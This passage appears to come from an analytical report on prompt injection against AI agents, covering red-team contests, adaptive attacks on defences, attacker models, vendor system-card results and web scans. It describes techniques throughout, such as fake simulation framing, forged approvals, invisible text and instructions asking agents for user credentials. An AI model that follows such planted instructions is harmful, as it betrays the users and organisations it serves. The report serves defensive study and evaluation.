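Other evidence also points to shared weaknesses. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Each attack told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls. The cloud company Lambda found something similar when it grouped 1,433 winning attacks from its own contest. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the company reports that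 a false claim of approval from a senior manager worked on an expenses agent, and that essentially the same tactic made a supply agent order 50 times too much stock.

If models share weaknesses, switching to another model of similar strength may give little protection against an attack that beats the best one. A guard layer that checks the agent with a general-purpose model might share those weaknesses too, although the Arena didn't test this. But attackers can't just practise on a weak model that they run themselves. The automated attacks by Hofer and colleagues didn't transfer to GPT-5 either, even though those written for several tasks at once worked well on new tasks for the same model. To beat a strong closed model, an attacker will often need to test on it directly, which gives its developer a chance to notice.

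### How the Arena differs from real attacks

Participants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off any guard layers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit on how often a single message would work.

However, each attacker could place only one text, and the agent had one turn to respond, although it could make several tool calls in that turn. An attacker who can send several messages, each building on the last, might do better. The results also depend heavily on the 50 most active participants, who accounted for about 88% of the activity. An average attacker would probably have done worse, but a few skilled people can do a lot of damage if others copy their texts.

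By contrast, every attempt failed in a more realistic challenge, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and Willison (2026) reports the result with some surprise. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to an email.

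At the Arena's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. But this challenge had only one target and one goal, like a single Arena scenario, and in most Arena scenarios nobody had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 either. The challenge shows that a current assistant with clear rules can be very hard to attack by email, at least for one kind of theft, but not that it would resist a false invoice or a misleading review.

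### Adaptive tests of published defences

The Arena tested models without guard layers. The 2025 test of 12 published defences that Willison discusses was by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argue that a defence should face an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security. Their attacks all followed the same basic loop:

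1. The attacker proposes a text.
2. The defended system processes the text, and the attacker scores the result.
3. The attacker keeps the most promising texts.
4. The attacker uses them to write the next attempt.

In some tests a person did this, and in others a program did. Four of the 12 defences concerned jailbreaks or simpler tasks without tools. The researchers tested the other eight on AgentDojo, where an automated search had these success rates:

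| Defence | Success rate of the adaptive search |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) | 96% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor (detectors) | over 90% each |
| PIGuard (detector) | 71% |
| MELON (action check) | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks succeeded in about 1% of cases against spotlighting and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Adaptive attacks often presented the harmful action as a routine step, such as one that company policy required.

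More than 500 people also attacked AgentDojo agents in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. On a smaller set of challenges that both the people and the search program tried, the program succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These rates show that the defences can be beaten, but they don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. When the search program attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after every try, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately set no tight limit on how much computing the attacks could use. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

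Later tests found the same problem, though not always on the same scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher.

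*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, although Claude took longer. The failure of 6,000 emails therefore seems less reassuring, because a program that learns from each response may succeed even after a crowd has failed.

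One defence in that study did work. Ordinary software checked each answer before the user received it, and no secret got past it in 15,000 attacks. But a known secret is much easier to check for than a wrong recipient.

Most of the 12 defences inspected text or relied on the model's judgement, so defences that restrict actions might do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) raises this question and proposes testing systems such as Progent and CaMeL against an attacker who knows their rules. The test would also count how often a defence requires the user's approval, because an attacker might persuade the user instead of the agent. Results so far are mixed, as MELON checks actions and still failed badly, but CaMeL held up well when Ma and colleagues revised their attacks against it.

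### Programs that write attacks

In 2025, people were still better than programs at finding new injections, but that had changed by July 2026, when OpenAI described a model trained specifically to find them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against one another. The attacker was rewarded when an injection worked, and the defenders were rewarded when they resisted it and finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks.

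GPT-Red found more working attacks on scenarios from the Arena than the human participants had. It could change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, but it could test its attacks on the target model and revise them. It found attacks that worked on every GPT-5 series model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which resists attacks better than those models. Outside attackers don't have GPT-Red, but they may eventually have something comparable.

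Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much the attacker's ability matters. They had 16 copies of a model work in teams, share notes and make up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wanted the agent to record a blood pressure reading. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked.

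| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was far more robust than the older and open models, but testing it with only the weaker attacker would have made it look immune. As an attacker starting with no stored techniques, Gemini 4 Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries. When it could save each technique that worked and use it in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%.

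The harmless goals probably make these rates higher than they would be for theft or sabotage. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous. They also switched off Google's separate guard layers. In a small test with those layers on, GLM-5.3's attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with about 25 tries per scenario. The scenarios, goals and number of tries also differed in this test, so the low rate doesn't show how much the guard layers helped.

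Automated attackers also make it harder to compare models fairly. Gray Swan trained its attacking program, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions, but warns that Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may therefore be best at finding weaknesses particular to Claude, which would make other models look safer than they are.

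### Repeated attacks in red-team data

Developers use successful attacks to train their agents. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives better protection, using two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each program attacked the same small models on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the combinations and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

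The researchers then trained copies of the models on each collection, either by rewarding good behaviour or by having the model imitate recorded examples of it. They tested each copy on 40 cases, with three kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

| Model and training method | Smaller collection (RL-Hammer) | Larger collection (PISmith) |
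|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the others could easily be chance. On Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size. The result doesn't mean that training on attacks is worse than no training. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks worked on them when Qwen3-4B had no protection. Even the weaker version resisted in more than half of them.

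The likely explanation is that the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing that trick everywhere than by looking for another. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these mostly reward different wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that it could satisfy such measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

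To measure repetition, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduced these descriptions to a small set of basic techniques. For each new attack, another model scored from 0 to 1 how fully the known techniques explained it. A collection that keeps gaining new techniques should explain unfamiliar attacks better as it grows.

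RL-Hammer's collection stopped improving at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's made no progress after the early stages. The researchers therefore built an attack program with an extra reward for new techniques:

extra reward = success × (1 − how fully known techniques explain the attack)

Here success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, so rewording an old trick adds almost nothing to the score. This program's collection scored about 0.60. The unfamiliar attacks were all of one type and a language model did the grading, so the scores are only a rough measure of variety.

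Agents trained with the full PIPETTE method did much better. On the three models tested this way, attackers who revised their texts about 250 times per case succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 difficult cases. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of harmless tasks, compared with 62% before training. Ordinary training on the two older collections had reduced Qwen's completion rate to between 49% and 61%, and Llama's from 40% to between 15% and 30%. PIPETTE also changed how the agents learned from the attacks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to greater variety.

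Detectors are also trained on collections of attacks, and repetition in those collections could weaken detectors in the same way, although He, Wang and colleagues trained only agents. A vendor's claim to have trained a detector on millions of attacks therefore means little unless we know roughly how many different techniques those attacks use.

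## What developers measure with and without safeguards

Developers can run the same attacks on a current model with its guard layers on and with them off. Because the model, tasks and attacker stay the same, these paired tests are the most direct evidence of what guard layers add. Anthropic publishes such results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, followed by cards for Opus 4.8 in May, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards against misuse, and the June tests used Mythos 5.

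### The paired tests

Anthropic tests three kinds of agent: those that write code, those that operate a computer through its screen, and those that use a web browser. It tests the first two with Shade, Gray Swan's attack program, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. For browser agents, it allows 10 attempts per scenario. An automated attacker wrote the browser attacks in February, and professional red-teamers found those in the later system cards.

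The guard layers are mostly detectors (probes, in the recent cards), and auto mode adds an action check. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without these layers, then with them. The model used extended reasoning in every test except February's browser test.

| Setting | Model and card | Attacker | Guard layers | Successful attempts, off → on | Scenarios beaten, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
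| Coding, 200 tries | Opus 4.6, February | Shade | Detectors | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | Opus 4.8, May | Shade, retrained | Probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5, June | As in May | Probes | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| | Opus 5, July | As in May | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1, September | As in May | Probes | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| | Fable 5.1, September | New, stronger Shade | Probes | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
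| Computer use, 200 tries | Opus 4.6, February | Stronger Shade | Detectors | 17.8% → 9.7% | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| | Opus 4.8, May | Shade, from the Opus 4.7 card | Probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5, June | As in May | Probes | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| | Opus 5, July | As in May | Probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| | Fable 5.1, September | As in May | Probes | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
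| Browser, 10 tries | Opus 4.6, February | Automated | Detectors | 0.49% → 0.08% | 2.83% → 0.77% of 389 |
| | Opus 4.8, May | Red-teamers' attacks | Probes | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5, June | As in May | Probes | 29.7% → 6.5% | 71 → 25 of 129 |
| | Opus 5, July | As in May | Auto mode | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| | Fable 5.1, September | Revised set | Auto mode | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

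Rows are comparable only if they use the same attacker and scenarios. The September results don't measure Fable 5.1 alone, because an older model answered some of the requests.

### The fall from 31.5% to 0.5%

Professional red-teamers searched for attacks that worked, and Anthropic tested these attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 web environments it had chosen. The attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with probes off and 0.5% with them on. The number of environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded fell from 81 to 5. A VentureBeat headline reported that the agent "got hijacked 31.5% of the time" before safeguards engaged. This matches the card, but the figure is the success rate of these selected attacks, not the share of ordinary browsing sessions that go wrong.

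The red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic notes that the attacks may therefore miss weaknesses particular to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't state whether the probes were on during this work. If they were off, the fall to 0.5% shows only that the probes catch attacks that weren't designed to evade probes.

### Why the gains differ so much

For the same model in the same card, probes cut successful attempts by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. The browser gain is probably so large because the attacks there were fixed texts written for another model, whereas Shade had trained on the coding and computer-use scenarios themselves. The gap between coding and computer use is harder to explain, but with only 14 computer-use cases, one or two in which probes block few attacks can dominate the average. The number of computer-use cases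 in which Shade succeeded at least once appeared to rise from seven to eight with probes on, but this is almost certainly noise, since in one case Shade failed all 200 attempts with probes off and succeeded once in 200 with them on.

The benefit also depends on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares several models on the same 129 browser environments. With guard layers off, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With the layers then in use, they succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the layers only reduced the success rate from 50.7% to 24.7%. A probe reads one model's internal activity, so some models may have better probes than others. Flagged text can still reach a model, so models may also differ in how well they heed the warning.

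Anthropic updated its guard layers in response to the Mythos 5 result. In the same browser test, the new version stopped every attack on Mythos 5 and cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6 to 1.16%. The July card gives identical results for Opus 4.8 under the name "auto mode", so the update probably added the action check. The improvement is large, but Anthropic made the update after seeing the earlier failures and tested it on the same environments, so new attacks would probably do somewhat better. Zero successes in 129 environments is also consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar environments.

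An attacker has to get past both layers of auto mode. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently, but the same false fact, such as a wrong account number for a payment the user requested, could get past both. The browser tests don't show how much each layer adds, because Anthropic reports results only with both on or both off.

For the hardest test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, this coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts with probes off and 18.21% with them on, but with 200 tries it eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios either way. The value of such a guard layer therefore depends on whether the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

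Probes helped Sonnet 5 much less in this test, reducing successful attempts from 19.47% to 15.76%. The probes and the model's own training may stop many of the same attacks, so that attacks that get past a fairly robust model also tend to get past its detector. If so, detectors will add less protection as models improve, well before the models' own failure rates reach zero. One model on one test is thin evidence, but the possibility matters for forecasting demand for detectors.

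### Testing the repeated-tries formula

The February computer-use test of Opus 4.6 is a good check on the formula for repeated attacks. With guard layers off, 17.8% of single tries succeeded. If every try had this chance independently, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)^200,

which falls short of certainty by about one part in 10^17. Shade should have beaten every case, but it beat 78.6% of them.

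The likely explanation is that the cases differed greatly in difficulty, as the Arena's scenarios did. The percentages fit 11 cases out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its later computer-use tests, so three cases seem to have resisted all 200 tries. A success rate per try of zero in those three and an average of 22.7% in the other 11 would reproduce both the 17.8% and the 78.6%. Luck probably doesn't explain the three cases, because even with a 1% chance per try, Shade would have had an 87% chance of beating each one.

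Opus 5 is a more extreme example. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of its computer-use attempts against that model, and from that rate the formula predicts at least one success in about nine of the 14 cases. But all the successes came in a single case, where about 7.6% of attempts worked.

Guard layers also look less effective when the attacker can keep trying. For Opus 4.6, they cut the success rate per try by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the share of cases beaten within 200 tries fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. If there were 14 cases, that is a difference of three. The rate per try is the better guide when an attacker sends one email to a thousand strangers, while the share of cases beaten matters more when a determined attacker has one valuable target.

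### What the 2.0% for Opus 5 means

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a much lower figure, 2.0%, from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark takes 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, chosen because they worked on several models, and applies them in 28 scenarios. The 2.0% is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, and the probability for a single attempt is 0.2%. Anthropic's guard layers were off in these tests.

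The 2.0% is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks that people developed against other models, so it doesn't show how often someone working specifically on Opus 5 would succeed. It also isn't the chance that an attacker will take over a given user's agent. Anthropic warns in the card that such sets can give "a false sense of security". In an example from the same card, Shade, which isn't limited to old texts, beat Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. That result overstates the risk, because Shade had trained on those same scenarios and had 200 tries at each.

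By September, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the 15-try figure for Opus 5 had risen from 2.0% in July to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did best on the expanded test at 1.0%, which made it nearly five times as robust as Opus 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with the July figure for Opus 5 would make it seem only twice as robust.

The July card also has figures for OpenAI's models. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and the chance of success within 15 attempts was 20.0%. The 15-attempt figure was 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was 20.8% for GPT-5.5, so Sol was hardly an improvement. OpenAI had reported that training with its attacking model, GPT-Red, made GPT-5.6 clearly more robust. Both results can be right if the training helped mainly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red finds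 and the contest used other kinds.

These comparisons come from Anthropic, which competes with the other developers, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic's models ran without its guard layers, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not be the model's rate without safeguards. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of those models had rates between 24% and 53%.

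### Whether models are becoming harder to attack

Anthropic repeated earlier models' results in later cards, which allows a comparison on the same tests. The table lists the models roughly in order of release and gives the share of attempts that succeeded with guard layers off.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | 5.9% |
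| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.46% | 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

The two newest models are much more robust than Sonnet 4.6 in all three settings. But some new models were more vulnerable than their predecessors, so a buyer can't assume that the next model will be safer for a particular job. Opus 4.8 was three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 in coding and about 15 times as vulnerable in computer use. Anthropic defends Opus 4.8's result with guard layers on as a better balance between robustness and false positives. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview in every column, and five times worse in the browser.

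Some of the differences also come from how Anthropic and Gray Swan made the tests. The coding attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6, which makes that model look weaker. The browser attacks came from work on Opus 4.7 and were not written for later models. This may explain part of the fall in the browser rate that VentureBeat described with each generation.

Extended reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. For Opus 4.8, it reduced the success rate of coding attacks from 17.44% to 7.03% but increased the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

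Attackers have improved too, and changing the attacker can matter more than changing the model. In February, an older computer-use attacker succeeded in 0.29% of tries against Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, while a stronger one succeeded in 20.0%. Different attackers produced the zero in coding and the 78.6% in computer use, though VentureBeat contrasted the two figures as if the same attack had moved to a new setting. With extended reasoning on, the older computer-use attacker had never succeeded against Opus 4.6.

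Coding followed a similar pattern. By May, the existing version of Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one. By July, that version's attack success rates were below 1%. In September, the next version succeeded in nearly every scenario. So models have become more robust against any given attacker, but these tests don't show that they have become more robust against the best attacker available at the time.

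### When one safeguard weakens another

The September coding results for Fable 5.1 look worse than those for Mythos 5 in June, although Fable 5.1 is newer and was tested against the same attacker. The cause is a separate safeguard, a classifier that flags requests that may involve hacking and can pass them to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Injected instructions in coding tasks apparently trigger this classifier often. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in this test, and 9.77% of attacks on those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of the attacks on them succeeded.

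In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a request it answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure. Its requests may have been easier, because the classifier had already removed those that looked most dangerous, but the older model was still clearly the weak point. A safeguard against misuse by users had made the agent easier for outsiders to attack, much as badly combined defences interfered with one another in the benchmark experiments.

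The same change makes it hard to compare Opus 5 across cards. The older coding attacker's success rate against it was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September, when Anthropic first included these fallbacks and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. The September figures more accurately describe what users get, but they are worse evidence about Opus 5 itself. They also show that when a guard layer hands a request to another model instead of blocking it, that model needs protection too.

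### What the cards leave out

The paired tests measure how many attacks guard layers stop, but not how many ordinary tasks they disrupt. This is a serious omission, because some detectors blocked a lot of ordinary work on AgentDyn. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports one trade-off. New browser detectors raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use as the previous ones, but attacks succeeded in 0.77% of scenarios (about three) instead of 0.26% (about one). This seems a good trade-off, but the card gives only the ratio of false alarms, so buyers can't work out how many to expect.

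The tests also don't cover other companies' products. Anthropic turns on its own probes by default in many of its agents and always runs them in Cowork, so the figures with guard layers off don't apply to Cowork users. Those figures are more relevant to a company that builds its own agent on the model and can't assume it comes with the same protection. But the gains from Anthropic's probes don't show how much that company would gain from an outside vendor's detector, which has to work without the model's activations.

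Small errors can also go unnoticed for months. Gray Swan found that reasoning had been left on in tests of Claude 5 models labelled as running without it. Correcting this raised the computer-use rate for Opus 5 without reasoning from the 0.39% in the July card to 3.57%. Outsiders couldn't easily have found the mistake because the scenarios are private.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models resist attack and that its guard layers work. It also decides which tests to keep. It reasonably retired one benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score, but each replacement interrupts the record of progress. But it also published the regressions in Opus 4.8, the failures of its fallback system and an attacker that beat Opus 5 in every coding scenario, all of which a company choosing results only for advertising would have left out.

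Anthropic's live contest for Opus 4.8 avoided some of the problems with old attacks. For a week, skilled red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking unnamed models in 12 scenarios, four each in tool use, coding and browser use. Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies but worse than Opus 4.7. The Claude models had no guard layers in the contest, so the results don't show how much guard layers would have helped against attackers who adapt to them.

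Other developers' published results are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. Google DeepMind ran automated attacks with and without guard layers, but the runs also differed in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the guard layers.

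The trend described here runs only to September. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2, notes that the card again has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 Astra models. These newer models may not continue the improvement, since robustness has both fallen and risen between models only weeks apart.

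## What scans of the web and security telemetry show

Red-team contests and developers' tests measure how often skilled attackers succeed, but not how often anyone attempts an attack outside a test. Evidence of those attempts comes from researchers who search the public web for planted instructions, and from telemetry, the data security companies collect from the systems they protect.

### How common planted instructions are

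In April 2026, Google published the results of a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages each month. The scan had three steps:

1. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of injections, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions or a sentence addressed to any AI reading the page.
2. Google's model Gemini judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
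3. People reviewed what was left.

Google needed the later steps because most of the first matches were harmless, such as research papers, security blogs and teaching material that quote injections to explain them.

Google didn't publish the number of injections it found, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives figures from a similar search of about half of the October 2025 archive. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. These pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly one website).

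These numbers depend heavily on what is counted. A few sites repeat the same text on many pages, and one injection, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages of only two sites. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page itself, so an agent that receives only the page never reads them.

The figure of 8 in a million is also a minimum. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. People have seen injections on social media, and Google plans to study those separately. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and ordinary text to everyone else. Web scans also miss email. Check Point Research, part of a security company, describes phishing messages with invisible text meant to mislead AI mail filters.

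A more serious problem is that both scans began with a list of known phrases, so they mostly count the crude injections that newer models resist best. They miss attacks such as forged approvals and false account numbers, which contain none of those phrases and got past many guard layers in the benchmark tests.

### What the instructions ask for

Google sorted most of its findings into six groups. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone of voice, and some were helpful guidance on how to summarise the page. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed only the other two groups, data theft and file destruction, as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. The destructive commands would do great damage if an agent obeyed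 them, but Google thought agents were unlikely to do so. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues found much the same. Their full collection has 15,387 injections, including 3,312 they added from two search engines for internet-connected machines. More than half are requests for garbage, such as random numbers. Only 157 contain commands meant to damage a system, and 13 are attempts to obtain secrets or the AI's own instructions.

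Security companies describe a more dangerous web. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, lists 22 techniques for building injections. Attackers shrink the text until it is invisible, spell it with lookalike letters, repeat it in several languages, or have a script assemble it after the page loads. Their aims range from producing nonsense output to making unauthorised payments, leaking contact lists and deleting databases. Data destruction made up 14.2% of aims in Unit 42's telemetry, while only 1% of injections in the academic collection contained damaging commands.

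Part of that gap may come from how Unit 42 finds its cases. Visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods it recorded, but Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible injections out of 15,387, so the two teams evidently looked at different parts of the web. Unit 42 also rates severity by the action requested, since it has little information about which instructions work. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling any visiting AI to delete its database as critical, even if the page's owner wrote it as a joke.

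Unit 42's most worrying case is a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Whoever made it had a clear motive and put in real work, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

In April, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One of the ten payloads tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Several of the others look less like crime. One tells the AI to credit the site's owner and keep mentioning cows. Another tells it not to reveal "the flag", which is what players search for in hacking puzzles, so the page may be part of one. The payload that Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani thinks the label may be a disguise,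 but a joke seems the simpler explanation.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July, has the clearest evidence of fraud. One site poses as documentation for a Python package and fills its code with search terms so that agents looking for the package will find it. Hidden text tells a coding agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced nine similar sites through the same GitHub account. It also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI systems to rank the fake site first.

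These lists overlap, so adding their cases together would count some twice. The site asking for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, and one of the ten scam sites that Zscaler reported in July was already on Unit 42's list in March.

Sewani also takes wording shared across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their collection. But site owners who copy a joke or a recipe for blocking bots would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

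### Injections by ordinary businesses

Site operators had planted about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Most of the rest were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user contributions. Attackers can hide instructions in comments on other people's sites, but this has so far been rare on the pages these scans cover.

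Many of these operators want publicity. Unit 42 found a spa whose page tells AI systems to write only praise, and Google found a long promotional injection that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a Microsoft investigation that found 50 cases, from 31 companies, involving links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the link also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which could slant its later recommendations.

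Other operators want AI crawlers to leave. In the academic collection, 4,093 injections try to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 try to expose bots. Some injections are counted in both figures. To expose a bot, a job application form might ask any AI filling it in to include a particular word. Much of the text asking for garbage is probably also meant to drive crawlers away, since they are its main target.

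Some of this arguably isn't an attack. A notice forbidding reuse is a fair request, and many people would want their agents to respect it. But a purchasing agent comparing suppliers' websites shouldn't favour one because its site contains hidden praise. A company could therefore want a guard layer even if no criminal targets it.

Alibaba Cloud went further than promotion or blocking. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in early December a developer's routine requests to the company's cloud services began to fail. Some of the error messages contained about 7,000 characters of English addressed to the AI agent that was making the requests. The text asked the agent to send back:

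- the user's login name and email address
- the computer's public internet address
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's name, its model and the tools it could use
- its task and the instructions it was working under

The developer's requests needed none of this. To find the source of the text, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate. The same text came back over a genuine connection to Alibaba Cloud, but only when a request included the exact string that identifies the company's official command-line tool. The developer ran these checks on one computer, and another user couldn't reproduce the result.

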